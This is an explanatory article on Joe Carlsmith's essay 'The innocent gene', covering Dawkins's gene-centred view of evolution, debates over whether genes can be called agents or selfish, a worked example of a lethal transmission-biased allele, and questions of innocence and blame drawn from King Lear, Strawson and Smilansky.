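# Joe Carlsmith's "The innocent gene": evolution, agency and blame

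## The essay and the gene-centred view of evolution

"The innocent gene" is a short essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about how people picture evolution. It starts from *The Selfish Gene*, the 1976 book in which the zoologist Richard Dawkins described genes as ruthless operators that build animals and plants to serve their own survival. Carlsmith offers a second picture, in which genes are passive patterns that want nothing and know nothing of the violence that has grown up around them. In the essay, which contains no new biology, he describes how his view of the living world changed while he was reading Dawkins and tries to work out why the change affected him so much.

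Carlsmith has a doctorate from Oxford and works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model, Claude, according to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*. When the essay appeared, he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he started working there full-time at the beginning of 2019.

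Carlsmith published the essay on his blog, Hands and Cities, and cross-posted it to the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The archive of LessWrong (2021) dates its copy to 5 April 2021 and lists a reading time of nine minutes, which fits a length of roughly two thousand words. The old blog now links to his personal website, which hosts the blog's posts.

The essay has four parts. "Microscopic Machiavellis" describes Dawkins's picture, "Sleeping beauties" recounts the moment Carlsmith let go of it, and "Gone transparent" examines why letting go felt like more than a return to common sense. The last part, "Tragedy", compares the resulting mood with the end of *King Lear* and discusses blame. Each part opens with lines from the play. The essay itself opens with a short poem by the Zen nun Chiyono about a patched-up water bucket whose bottom finally falls out.

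### The gene's-eye view

Natural selection happens wherever things differ in ways that are inherited and that affect how many copies or offspring they leave. In the familiar account, which centres on organisms, fast antelopes outlive slow ones and have more young, so antelopes get faster. Dawkins accepts these facts but argues that anyone who wants to know what selection sorts in the long run should follow the gene rather than the antelope. Biologists call this the gene's-eye view.

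Dawkins's reason is that genes can last far longer than individual bodies. An antelope lives for some years and dies. Each of its young gets only half its DNA, and chromosomes swap segments before they go into an egg or sperm cell, so the antelope's exact combination of DNA occurs once and then breaks up. A short stretch of DNA can survive this shuffling intact, and copies of it may exist in thousands of bodies at once and persist for thousands of generations. Dawkins uses "gene" to mean a stretch short enough to last in this way, and when he speaks of what a gene gains or loses, he is referring to all its copies. This matters because a small advantage can add up over evolutionary time only in something that lasts long enough to accumulate it.

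Bodies still matter, because genes succeed or fail through them. A gene for weak legs disappears when lions eat the antelopes that carry it. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins distinguishes "replicators", the things that form lineages of copies, from "survival machines" or "vehicles", the large communal structures in which DNA molecules group together. On this account, an organism is a survival machine that genes have jointly built and that carries and copies them.

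"Selfish" is also a technical term. A gene is selfish if its effects favour the spread of its own copies over rival versions of the same gene. The word doesn't imply a motive, and the animal carrying the gene may or may not behave selfishly.

That last point is easy to miss, and much of Dawkins's book deals with it. Take a gene that inclines a bird to help its full sister raise her chicks. Suppose the help costs the bird one chick of its own and lets the sister raise three more than she otherwise would. The sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene by descent from their parents. So the gene loses one chick's worth of copying through the helper and gains, on average, one and a half through the sister. It spreads. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the condition in general form in 1964:

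*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which in simple cases is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. For a first cousin, *r* is one in eight, so the same sacrifice for the same three chicks would return only three-eighths of a chick's worth of copying, and a gene for making that sacrifice for cousins would die out.

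The bird in the example is unselfish by any ordinary standard, since it ends up with fewer young than it could have had, but the gene is selfish in Dawkins's sense. By the same reasoning, as Carlsmith points out in his summary of the book, a gene can also spread by damaging or using up the body it sits in, provided that enough copies survive elsewhere.

### Genes as schemers

Dawkins deliberately imagines genes wanting things, though nothing so far requires it. He proposes that readers will predict and explain the effects of evolution better if they think of genes as trying to survive, with no regard for anything else. He writes that genes have no conscious aims and that he could put all his loose talk back into "respectable terms". For example, "the gene wants the bird to help its sister" becomes "birds with this version of the gene helped their sisters, so more copies of this version got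 through, and it became common". The second version is safer but longer, and few people could think through a complicated case of animal conflict in that style. Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades over whether the shorthand is harmless.

Carlsmith is more interested in how the gene-centred view affects the imagination. He reads *The Selfish Gene* as offering a vision and an aesthetic as well as a theory, and he thinks the vision is a large part of why the book has lasted. In the introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, Dawkins grants that he might have stressed how long genes last, how they cooperate, or the altruism of the organisms they produce. The book instead stresses selfishness, and its mood is close to Tennyson's line about nature "red in tooth and claw", which Dawkins quotes with approval. Carlsmith notes that Dawkins shifts the violence from Tennyson's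 animals to the genes behind them. Carlsmith compares these genes to mafia bosses giving orders from a smoky bar, with the wolf as hired muscle.

Carlsmith's main example is Dawkins's account of *Sacculina carcini*, a barnacle relative that parasitises green crabs, feeding through roots it grows deep into their tissues. It attacks the testicles or ovaries early and leaves the organs that keep the crab alive until later. Dawkins thinks this order is probably no accident, because the parasite can feed on the crab's body but gains nothing from the energy the crab puts into eggs or sperm. A castrated crab puts that energy into growth instead, and Dawkins likens it to a fattened bullock. In gene's-eye terms, parasite genes that cause castration leave more copies than those that don't, even though the effect appears in the body of another species. Dawkins describes genes as reaching through organisms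 in this way to manipulate the world outside.

Dawkins reports that one reader blamed the book for bouts of depression lasting more than a decade, and that a publisher lost three nights' sleep over what he saw as its cold, bleak message. Dawkins answered that such people were shooting the messenger, and that they should look for warmth in human life instead of in the universe. Carlsmith finds this a little too quick, because Dawkins had set out to make his readers see the facts in a particular way, as well as to report them, and these readers had done so.

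### From schemers to patterns

Carlsmith had a milder case of the same trouble. A few years before he wrote the essay, he reread parts of *The Selfish Gene* and, over several chapters, began without quite noticing to read "selfish" in its ordinary moral sense. He felt a kind of resistance to the genes and to the suffering they seemed willing to cause. He thinks he may even have resented his own genes for their indifference to the decay and death of a body that does so much for them.

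To explain how he came to this view, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins's more technical second book. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that can appear to face down to the right or up to the left. As a viewer stares at it, it flips from one to the other, though the drawing hasn't changed. Dawkins wants a similar flip in how people look at life. At first they see individual organisms, and know in the abstract that these contain smaller parts. Then the bodies "seem to have gone transparent", and people see the fragments of DNA competing inside.

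Carlsmith's example is a lion, which we first see as an actor that hunts and fights on its own account. After the flip to the gene-centred view, the lion becomes armour, with claws and muscle that protect the genes inside it, and the genes now seem to be the real king of the jungle, controlling the lion. Richard Ngo, summarising the essay in *The innocent self*, distinguishes two things that this flip transfers from the lion to the genes. The first is agency, which is useful to transfer because treating the genes as though they "want" the lion to hunt gives good predictions. The second is moral agency, the status of something that can be judged for its deeds. People tend to transfer it along with agency without noticing, and a loaded word like "selfish" encourages this.

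The picture then changed again, though Carlsmith doesn't remember why. He looked at the little Machiavellis and saw "little patterns that know not what they do". In this third picture, tiny arrangements of matter are always forming and falling apart through ordinary physics. The first genes were arrangements like these, no more ambitious than the rest, but they "snagged", meaning that what happened around them tended to preserve and repeat them. Over billions of years, increasingly elaborate structures gathered around the repeating patterns without anyone building them, first membranes and cells, and later brains, muscles and fangs. Carlsmith now calls the lion an eddy, like the swirl that forms in a river where something has caught on the bottom, which can be large and violent even though the snag did nothing to make it so.

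The second part takes its title from a fairy-tale image. Carlsmith writes that genes are a mix of Sleeping Beauty and Helen of Troy. Ships sail and princes and dragons die on their account, but the genes see and understand none of it. Under an illustration from the tale, he remarks that the lady has no interest in anyone castrating crabs for her.

Carlsmith admits that in one way all this is obvious. Dawkins never believed that genes had aims, and anything one has been pretending is an agent will look innocent once the pretence stops. But the essay depends on the third picture being different, for Carlsmith, from the first, in which organisms were solid and in charge. He had stopped seeing the lion as the agent and had seen the genes as agents instead. When he stopped seeing the genes that way, he did not go back to seeing the lion as one. The lion was still armour, but around something that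 had no wish for protection. The natural world was still at war, but the war was "fought for no one". He found himself thinking that the whole thing was innocent, and it felt as though a bottom had dropped out and the wind could blow straight through, a feeling he links to Chiyono's bucket.

Carlsmith says the new picture lacks the predictive power of the selfish gene, but it seems to him truer and possibly more remarkable. In this picture, the houseplants in his room and the brain cells he uses to think about them have grown up partly around very old snags.

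### What Carlsmith sets aside

Carlsmith sets aside two large questions. One is whether Dawkins has the biology right. He mentions the "Darwin Wars", the quarrels among evolutionary theorists over selection and adaptation, but takes no side, and says he isn't sure how much the central premises are disputed. The quarrels have continued. Weir (2026), in *Crystallising Darwinism*, welcomed the fiftieth-anniversary reissue of *The Selfish Gene* as the return of an essential explanation of how life evolves. A few months later the historian Nathaniel Comfort dismissed the book in *Nature* as outdated, and Coyne (2026), in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50*, defended it. According to Coyne, Comfort favours the "Extended Evolutionary Synthesis", a programme that would replace the standard synthesis of natural selection and Mendelian genetics. Coyne has argued against that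 programme for years.

Carlsmith sets aside the question of how much of the natural world, including human behaviour, genes best explain, though the image of the lion as armour could be read to mean that everything a lion or a person does is caused by its DNA. He adds that Dawkins is not naive about the question either, and refers readers to chapters 2 and 3 of *The Extended Phenotype*, where Dawkins argues against genetic determinism and describes the limits on how well selection can fit an organism to its surroundings.

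## Whether genes or evolution can be said to have aims

Readers of *The Selfish Gene* can take Dawkins to mean that genes have aims, that it is useful to describe genes as if they had aims, or that evolution as a whole is trying to achieve something. Carlsmith denies that genes have aims but accepts that it is useful to describe them as if they did. He doesn't ask whether evolution has an aim, though a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay came close to asking. The commenter quoted the saying "Don't hate the player, hate the game", suggested distinguishing the genes from the process that sorts them, and added that the process is not an agent either.

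In as-if agency, a biologist treats a thing as though it had goals because this helps explain how selection shaped it. According to *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha 2023)*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher Samir Okasha, this leaves open whether the thing really has any attributes of an agent.

### An allele that kills

An invented example shows how well the description can work. Each animal has two copies of every gene, one from each parent, and is normally equally likely to pass on either. Suppose an animal with one copy of a certain allele (a version of a gene) passes it to 90% of its offspring instead of 50%. Suppose also that any offspring with two copies of this allele dies before it can breed, and that the animals mate at random.

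Let *p* be the allele's frequency among newly conceived offspring. A share *p*² of them get two copies and die, and a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) get one. Among the survivors, the share with one copy is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*²), which simplifies to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). These animals put the allele into 90% of their eggs and sperm, so its frequency in the next generation is

2(0.9)*p* / (1 + *p*)

| Generation | Frequency of the allele | Offspring that die |
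|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 15% | 2% |
| 10 | 66% | 43% |
| 15 | 79% | 63% |
| Long run | 80% | 64% |

While the allele is rare, it is almost never paired with another copy, and its frequency nearly doubles each generation. As it becomes common, more of its copies end up in offspring that die, and its frequency settles at 80%. With ordinary 50% transmission, the formula would be *p*/(1 + *p*), and the allele would slowly disappear.

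One could have predicted the rise without any algebra from the slogan "the gene wants to spread" alone, while assuming that animals "want" as many young as possible would have led to the opposite prediction. Yet the formula contains only a frequency, a rate of transmission and the deaths of offspring with two copies, and no term for wanting. The slogan gives the direction of change but not the 80%, and it fits badly with where the process ends, because a gene that really wanted to be copied, and could think ahead, might hold back before it killed most of the young on which its future copies depend.

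House mice carry a real example of something similar to this allele, a long block of chromosome called the t-haplotype, which contains many genes. Males with one copy often pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, while females pass it to the usual half. In many versions of the block, embryos with two copies die. In others, males with two copies are sterile. Limiting the biased transmission to males greatly changes the result of the same kind of calculation. If fathers pass on the lethal allele 90% of the time and mothers 50%, its frequency settles at a level where 20% of offspring die. Biologists generally find the t-haplotype in wild mice less often than such models predict.

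### Midgley and Dawkins on "selfish"

In 1979 the philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling*, attacked Dawkins for calling genes selfish. They can't be selfish, she wrote, "any more than atoms can be jealous". She didn't accept that the word was a harmless figure of speech. She held that a scientific model is a pruned metaphor. Biologists who speak of a "mechanism", for example, have dropped the idea that mechanisms need an inventor, and they shouldn't bring the inventor back to make their writing more vivid. Everyone agrees that the "selfish gene" metaphor has to drop conscious motive. But Midgley thought Dawkins depended on it, because he had no other way to get from selfish genes to selfish people, as when he urged readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish".

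Midgley also made a comparison that anticipates Carlsmith's patterns by four decades. Travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert may have unknowingly used up resources that would have saved other people. We can infer from their survival that they were strong enough for that desert, but nothing about their characters. She argued that the survival of our genes likewise shows only that they are strong.

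Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, answered that Midgley had ignored how biologists define "selfish" and "altruistic". They call an entity altruistic if it raises another's chances of survival while lowering its own, and selfish if it does the reverse. Dawkins said he did not mean the words even as metaphors, and compared Midgley's objection to telling physicists that particles cannot have charm, which is also a technical term. By the biologists' definition, an oak would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so cast less shade on nearby saplings, though nobody supposes that oaks have feelings.

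Midgley also objected that genes work together in complicated ways, so nobody can treat each one as an independent player with its own strategy. Dawkins replied that a gene "for" a trait is only a gene that makes a difference to it. Changing one word in a recipe may change the whole cake, though no crumb corresponds to that word. Selection acts on differences between versions of the recipe, so it can favour a single gene even though that gene builds nothing alone.

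Dawkins's definition makes sense of the sentence "genes are selfish", but it doesn't justify "we are born selfish", since genes that are selfish in his sense can build generous animals, such as the bird that helps her sister. In his reply he doubted that human emotions are fundamentally selfish, and in the introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition he called the phrase "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence. Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for her impatient tone but kept her basic objections. Carlsmith's reaction gives her some support, since he resented the genes even though he knew that the personification was a metaphor.

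### The gene as a maximising agent

In 2011 two biologists, Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, tried to make talk of genes with goals mathematically exact. They described the same population in two ways and showed how to translate between them. One description is ordinary population genetics, in which the expected change that selection causes is

cov(*w*, *g*)

Here *g* is a number assigned to each gene copy, for example 1 if it is the allele of interest and 0 if it isn't, and *w* is the number of copies it is expected to leave in the next generation, where the average is one. The covariance is positive when copies with a high *g* leave more descendants than the rest. The other description is a maximising problem, in which an agent looks for the highest-scoring strategy in a set of possible ones. Gardner and Welch treat the gene as the agent, its effect on the organism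 as the strategy and, in the simplest case, its expected number of copies as the score.

They then proved that statements in one description match statements in the other. If every gene already follows the best strategy available, selection changes no frequencies and no new allele can spread. If all the genes do equally badly, selection again changes no frequencies, but a better allele would spread if a mutation introduced it. If some do better than others, the covariance between score and *g* gives the change.

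The lethal allele shows why the score has to be assigned to the gene. A copy of it leaves on average 1.8/(1 + *p*) copies, which is more than one until the allele reaches a frequency of 80%, even as more and more of the animals' young die. So saying that the gene is "doing well" has an exact meaning and doesn't require the gene to have a mind. Gardner and Welch say much the same in general terms, that one can use the metaphor of agency to predict the behaviour of a system that contains no intentions.

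Gardner and Welch's result covers selection but not mutation or chance, and it doesn't show that any gene ever finds its best strategy. It also applies only when the gene alone controls the trait in question. Many genes and the environment shape an eye, so the agents in this theory mostly have to be judged by smaller things, such as the proteins they encode. Each agent is a physical piece of DNA. Dawkins had described all the copies of an allele as one spread-out agent, but Gardner and Welch argue that an allele is more like a strategy than an agent that chooses one.

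They also think the theory has the wrong name. When genes affect one another's success, each gene behaves as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on other genes in proportion to their relatedness. A gene can then be altruistic, giving up copies of itself so that related genes leave more.

### Whether the description misleads

Being able to translate between two languages doesn't settle which one biologists should use. Gardner (2019) defends the language of goals on practical grounds, since people stuck on a logical problem often solve it easily once someone restates it in terms of agents with goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of thinking the intentional stance. For instance, a player can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and working out what a sensible opponent would play, without knowing anything about its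 circuits.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) debated whether to take this stance towards genes. The exchange consists of three reviews of a book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had warned against the stance, along with his replies. Dennett refused to draw a sharp line between things that really have aims and things that we only describe that way, because he thinks a Darwinian should expect borderline cases everywhere. He also complained that the book gave no examples of biologists misled by this way of talking. If Dennett is right, the difference between having aims and behaving as if one had them is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith cannot separate the two as cleanly as he does when he says we are "only pretending" that genes are agents.

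Godfrey-Smith admitted that he had not compared the good and bad results of such talk, but he gave an example from the biologists Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some microbes carry an allele, A or B, that makes them produce a chemical that helps their neighbours but reduces their own reproduction. A microbe with both alleles dies. Suppose A-producers live beside B-producers, and non-producers live beside one another. If making the chemical reduces a microbe's offspring by one and receiving it adds three (figures chosen here for illustration), each producer has a net gain of two offspring and the non-producers gain nothing. Both alleles spread, although the chemical from A-producers never helps another copy of A.

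Someone who thinks altruism needs a selfish gene that collects the benefits will find no such gene here, and will wrongly expect the helping to die out. A defender of agent talk could say that A and B are trading, as selfish agents often do. Godfrey-Smith answers that this only repeats that both alleles do well. The example counts against the habit of looking for benefits that return to copies of the same gene. It is a weaker objection to Dennett's stance in general, because someone who thought of A and B as traders from the start would have predicted the outcome.

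His other worry is that talk of agendas has a "peculiar psychological power", as he puts it in the book. He borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons and plots behind everything that evolution produces. Carlsmith's talk of microscopic Machiavellis closely fits that description.

Okasha thinks that describing something as an agent is justified only under certain conditions. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the main condition is unity of purpose, which means that the thing's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its own fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, but they fail it when their genes work against each other. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria, which plants generally inherit through the mother, make the plant male-sterile. Male sterility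 can be treated as a goal of those genes, because it helps them get into the next generation, but it can't sensibly be treated as a goal of the plant.

The lethal allele creates a similar conflict between an animal's genes, which is hidden if we treat the whole animal as one agent. When the allele has reached a frequency of 80%, an animal with one copy loses 72% of its young, because the allele is in 90% of its own eggs or sperm and in 80% of those they join. A gene elsewhere in its body that restored fair transmission, at 50%, would cut the loss to 40%, so selection would favour that gene.

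Wilson doubts that the condition can settle which things count as agents. One could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, and people are still agents even though their goals often conflict. He adds that genes meet the condition too easily if their only purpose is to outdo rival alleles. Okasha himself grants that genes neither pursue goals in their behaviour nor respond flexibly to their surroundings, so their adaptations are the only reason left to call them agents.

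As-if agency is therefore most convincing for unusual genes. Godfrey-Smith argues that most genes have no clear boundaries, so nobody can count them, but he treats some genes that bias their own transmission as possible exceptions. Such genes often lie in a long stretch of chromosome that has been flipped around, which protects it from the usual shuffling and keeps it together as a unit. The t-haplotype is one example. Most of the genes that help build a lion's claws aren't like this, and biologists can usually talk about what the lion needs instead.

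### Evolution as an optimiser

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, writes that Darwinism rules out a goal for the evolutionary process but leaves room for goals in the organisms it produces. Other writers personify the process but heavily qualify the comparison. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls evolution a "blind idiot god" obsessed with inclusive fitness. In his account, evolution is an optimiser only in a limited sense. It keeps finding designs that get genes copied, but only by retaining what has already worked, and it has no foresight and can't redesign a creature from scratch.

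Yudkowsky uses this to explain why people don't spend their lives trying to maximise their genetic fitness. An animal that eats fat in autumn may survive the winter and breed in spring, but most animals could never work that out. Selection instead produced brains that find fat delicious. Once humans could plan, they planned how to get fat, sugar and sex, and eventually invented contraception. Creatures' aims are their own, even though selection shaped them.

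He also denies that the god has a single purpose. Foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes, so there are "as many evolutions as species". The lethal allele suggests that selection lacks a single purpose even within one species. Selection there reduces the share of offspring that survive from nearly all to 36%, and then favours any gene that suppresses the allele. Midgley objected to a single aim for a different reason. She argued that saying selection aims at maximum genetic fitness explains nothing, because having high fitness just means being selected, and how well a creature has done depends on when we count its descendants. So "evolution wants" is a poorer shorthand than "the gene wants", which at least lets us predict that the lethal allele will spread.

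### The lion's missing agency

When Carlsmith stopped imagining genes as agents, he did not go back to imagining the lion as one. Later in the essay he writes that genes may not be agents, "but humans are, and lions too". These passages would conflict if the first were an argument rather than a description of what he imagined.

Dawkins's change of view is compatible with the lion being an agent, because it concerns what selection sorts in the long run and leaves open whether the sorted genes build creatures with aims. Okasha discusses two marks of goal-directed behaviour proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel: a system can reach its goal by different routes, and it keeps to the goal when something disturbs it. A lion that cuts off an antelope's escape, or changes direction when the antelope turns, shows both. The lethal allele, by contrast, has the same effect on transmission whatever happens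 to the animals around it. Okasha gives reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is an objective natural kind, but on any of the usual accounts a lion is more plausibly goal-directed than a gene.

Carlsmith describes something he imagined, so his report can be accurate even if it is a poor inference. A poor inference does, however, affect his image of a war "fought for no one". He immediately adds "or at least, no one warlike", but a lion that fights for food is fighting for itself. The image holds only if it means that no one had the lion made for a purpose.

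### What "truer" can mean

Carlsmith calls the innocent picture "the truer image", although it predicts less. Both pictures fit the same biology, so a reader who thinks of genes as patterns will calculate the same 80% for the lethal allele as one who thinks of them as schemers.

"Truer" could also mean that the image suggests fewer false things. The image of patterns does better on that measure, because the image of schemers suggests desire, cunning and indifference to suffering, and genes have none of these. Dennett might reply that there is no exact point at which "as if" ends and real aims begin, but a gradual scale can still put genes far below lions. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, but risk leaving things out.

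The innocent picture also suggests some false things. It likens genes to a sleeping beauty, who has done nothing to bring the princes to her door, or to a snag in a river, which merely stays where it is. Genes have no intentions, but they do have effects, and the common ones are common largely because of those effects. The t-haplotype, for example, contains genes that damage a male's sperm, but sperm that carry the block escape most of the harm, which is how it reaches so many of his offspring. "Passive" is therefore the wrong word for it. Someone who thought the lethal allele had simply got stuck would have no reason to expect it to climb from 1% to 80%.

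## What it means to call genes innocent, and who can still be blamed

Carlsmith's case for calling genes innocent depends on their lack of intentions, so it survives the objection that genes are far from passive. He doesn't set the case out step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. Nothing is to blame for a harm unless it is an agent with some will or knowledge.
2. Genes have neither.
3. So genes are not to blame for the harm that comes about through them.

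The opening premise needs a small correction, because people blame one another for some harm that nobody wanted or foresaw. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist he didn't see because he was reading a text message. He didn't want to hit anyone, but we blame him because he could have looked. A gene can't look or take care in any other way, so it is still innocent. Few people would dispute this. Dawkins and Midgley, who agreed on little else, both denied that genes have motives.

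For Carlsmith, the word "innocence" also suggests that people might go beyond withholding blame and care for the innocent thing, or even love it, "despite the harm it does and has done". He offers this as a possibility to bear in mind and doesn't claim to have proved it. But he is now using the word in two senses. A landslide is innocent in the sense that nobody can blame it. When people call a child innocent, they usually also feel some tenderness and a wish to protect the child. The numbered argument shows only that genes are innocent in the first sense.

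### "Neither innocent nor guilty"

A commenter on LessWrong objected that calling genes "innocent" wrongly praises them, just as calling them "selfish" wrongly insults them. The commenter proposed coining a word with the scientific meaning of "selfish" but without its moral overtones. Carlsmith largely agreed, saying that "neither innocent nor guilty" is the least misleading description, though he found "innocent" evocative. He asked whether the commenter had a replacement for "selfish" in mind.

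Carlsmith says in the essay that "the whole thing", meaning the living world and not just its genes, is best described as neither guilty nor innocent. Only something capable of doing wrong can be either, so neither word applies to a molecule. He still uses "innocent" as a corrective. He may have started to see nature as guilty while reading Dawkins, and he thinks the word can help people who have done the same.

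This defence supports less than he wants it to. Calling genes innocent may rid a reader of resentment towards them, but it gives him no reason to love them. A reader who never resented them doesn't need the corrective. The genes of the smallpox virus were as blameless as any others. They knew nothing of the roughly 300 million people the disease killed in the twentieth century, and hardly anyone thinks their innocence was a reason to mourn them when vaccination wiped the virus out.

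People love a baby for more than its blamelessness. A baby can be cold, hungry or frightened, so caring for it can help it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a gene in that way. Caring about "the whole thing" makes more sense, because the living world includes animals that suffer. But we would have reason to care about their suffering even if genes were as wicked as Carlsmith had once half felt they were.

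Innocence can remove an obstacle. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson described "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are our responses to the good or ill will that others show us. Someone who treads on another person's hand by accident may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but only the second person earns resentment. Strawson thought that we often take a different, "objective" attitude towards people we can't regard as responsible, such as small children, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. He held that this attitude excludes resentment and forgiveness but can include pity and even some kinds of love.

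On Strawson's account, Carlsmith resented his genes because he was mistaken about what they are, and once the resentment had gone he was free to love them for some other reason. The end of the essay suggests one, his wonder at how much has grown up around such ancient patterns. His phrase "know not what they do" suggests forgiveness instead, because in Luke's Gospel Jesus uses it to ask God to forgive the people crucifying him. But those people had wills and knew part of what they were doing, so there was something to forgive, whereas genes have done nothing that could be forgiven.

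### Blame in *King Lear*

Carlsmith uses tragedy to explain the attitude he has in mind. Shakespeare's Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him, and they later leave him outside in a storm. One of them, Regan, and her husband Cornwall gouge out the eyes of the Earl of Gloucester, who had tried to help the king. This makes audiences angry. But Lear and Gloucester soon look for causes beyond the daughters. Lear rages at the thunder and asks whether anything in nature makes hearts so hard, and the blinded Gloucester says that the gods kill people for sport, as boys kill flies.

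At the end of a tragedy, when the stage is covered in bodies, blame seems less fitting to Carlsmith, even towards the gods, and he feels more sadness, comprehension and even love. The audience can still blame the characters, but that blame is "suffused by" a larger feeling. Picturing genes as innocent gives Carlsmith some of that feeling.

Carlsmith is describing a mood here, and the play makes it believable that someone in this mood could still blame people. While Cornwall is blinding Gloucester, one of Cornwall's own servants draws a sword to stop him and fatally wounds him. However much sadness and understanding an audience feels at the end, it has no reason to think the servant was wrong. Gloucester's treacherous son Edmund jeers at people who blame their misdeeds on the stars, and he could have jeered at people who blame their genes. Lear, in his madness, goes further than Carlsmith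 and declares that nobody offends. The third part of Carlsmith's essay opens with lines from shortly before this, when Lear tells Gloucester to let a judge and a thief change places and then guess which is which.

Audiences reach this wide view when the killing is over and they can't help anyone, but the killing in nature continues. Carlsmith acknowledges that "teeth and claws are still bloody".

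### Guilty people made of innocent parts

Carlsmith writes that innocent genes do not nullify human sins or responsibilities, and neither do innocent particles or physical laws. The comparison with particles is strong because, if having innocent parts made a person innocent, nobody could ever have been guilty of anything, whatever biologists had discovered about genes. The inference from innocent parts to an innocent whole is also bad, since a newspaper article can be libellous although no letter in it is. Carlsmith says there is an "art" to keeping several levels of description in mind and using each concept where it is appropriate.

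A harder problem is that people don't choose what made them who they are. Lenman (2002), in *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, imagines a gentle man who becomes violent after a head injury and gets into trouble with the law. He is hard to blame because he didn't choose the injury. But a murderer born with a similar brain didn't choose his brain either, and the same reasoning seems to excuse everyone. The philosopher Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, argues that nobody is truly responsible for what they do, because they would have to be the cause of themselves in certain crucial mental respects, and nothing can be the cause of itself.

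Carlsmith mentions this problem but doesn't try to solve it. He takes the phrase "unfolding of the given" from Saul Smilansky, a philosopher who thinks both sides are partly right. In *The Reality of Free Will*, Smilansky (2024) describes a prisoner who meets every ordinary condition for blame. He is a sane adult who deliberately committed a serious offence and has no excuse. Smilansky holds that the prisoner is still a victim of the circumstances that formed him, since those were ultimately beyond his control.

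Smilansky still thinks that blame is real and often justified. He imagines a junior manager who regularly parks in spaces reserved for disabled drivers. When a disabled driver confronts him, the manager could say that he can't help it, because that is the sort of person he is and determinism is true. But nothing is stopping him from moving his car, and Smilansky thinks that anything he says in his own defence will sound hypocritical. Even so, Smilansky calls blame "shallow", because it ignores how people came to be as they are.

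Lenman's main objection is that ordinary justice isn't missing anything deeper. Smilansky agrees that ultimate responsibility requires an incoherent kind of freedom, in which people somehow create their own characters. If ultimate justice requires that freedom, it is incoherent too, so it makes little sense to call ordinary justice shallow for falling short of it. Lenman also sees why people are drawn to Smilansky's view. We blame a murderer for being in a cell, but not a kidnapped man, because we care about what people control. It is then tempting to ask whether anyone ultimately controls anything, and answering no removes the distinction between the two men.

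In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), Smilansky argued that a widespread false belief in this stronger freedom protects ordinary morality, and that this is broadly a good thing. Carlsmith hopes people can manage with skill instead of illusion, but he doesn't argue that they can. His comparison with particles shows that genes add no threat to responsibility beyond the one physics already posed, so it won't change the mind of someone who thinks physics has destroyed responsibility.

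### Whether a lion can be guilty

Carlsmith writes that particular things can still be guilty, and that genes may not be agents "but humans are, and lions too". Together, these statements suggest that a lion could be guilty. But having aims and acting on them is not enough for guilt, as one of Smilansky's examples shows. A one-year-old can deliberately do things he knows his parents dislike, and can even try to manipulate them. If he wakes them at night because he wants milk, it would be monstrous to blame him. If a 17-year-old does the same, his parents can reasonably blame him, because he can understand why he should let them sleep and get the milk himself.

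A lion is much more like the baby. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. The lion is an agent, but nobody can give it a reason to spare the cubs, and it shows no sign of being able to ask itself whether it should. So it too is blameless, even though, unlike a gene, it has aims. Carlsmith may have meant only that lions are real fighters, which would fit his next sentence, about wars that still rage. If so, calling the lion an agent explains why it is fighting for itself but leaves open whether anyone can blame it.

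### Genes and blame in Harden's *Original Sin*

Kathryn Paige Harden, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent more than two decades studying how genes influence behaviour, including behaviour that people condemn. Her book *Original Sin* came out in March 2026. Dawkins explained why some genes spread, while Harden studies why people differ, but both subjects lead readers to wonder whether genes excuse what people do.

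In Literary Hub's *Kathryn Paige Harden on Behavior, Genetics, and Blame*, an edited podcast conversation, Harden said that aggression and antisocial behaviour are as genetic as body weight, autism or sexual orientation. She explained in Big Biology's *The Genetics of Vice* that each common genetic variant has a very small effect. The effects of genes are also hard to separate from how other people respond. Adoption studies have found that children at high genetic risk of antisocial behaviour tend to draw colder and harsher treatment from adults. That treatment makes the behaviour worse, and the children do best with warmth and discipline that isn't punitive.

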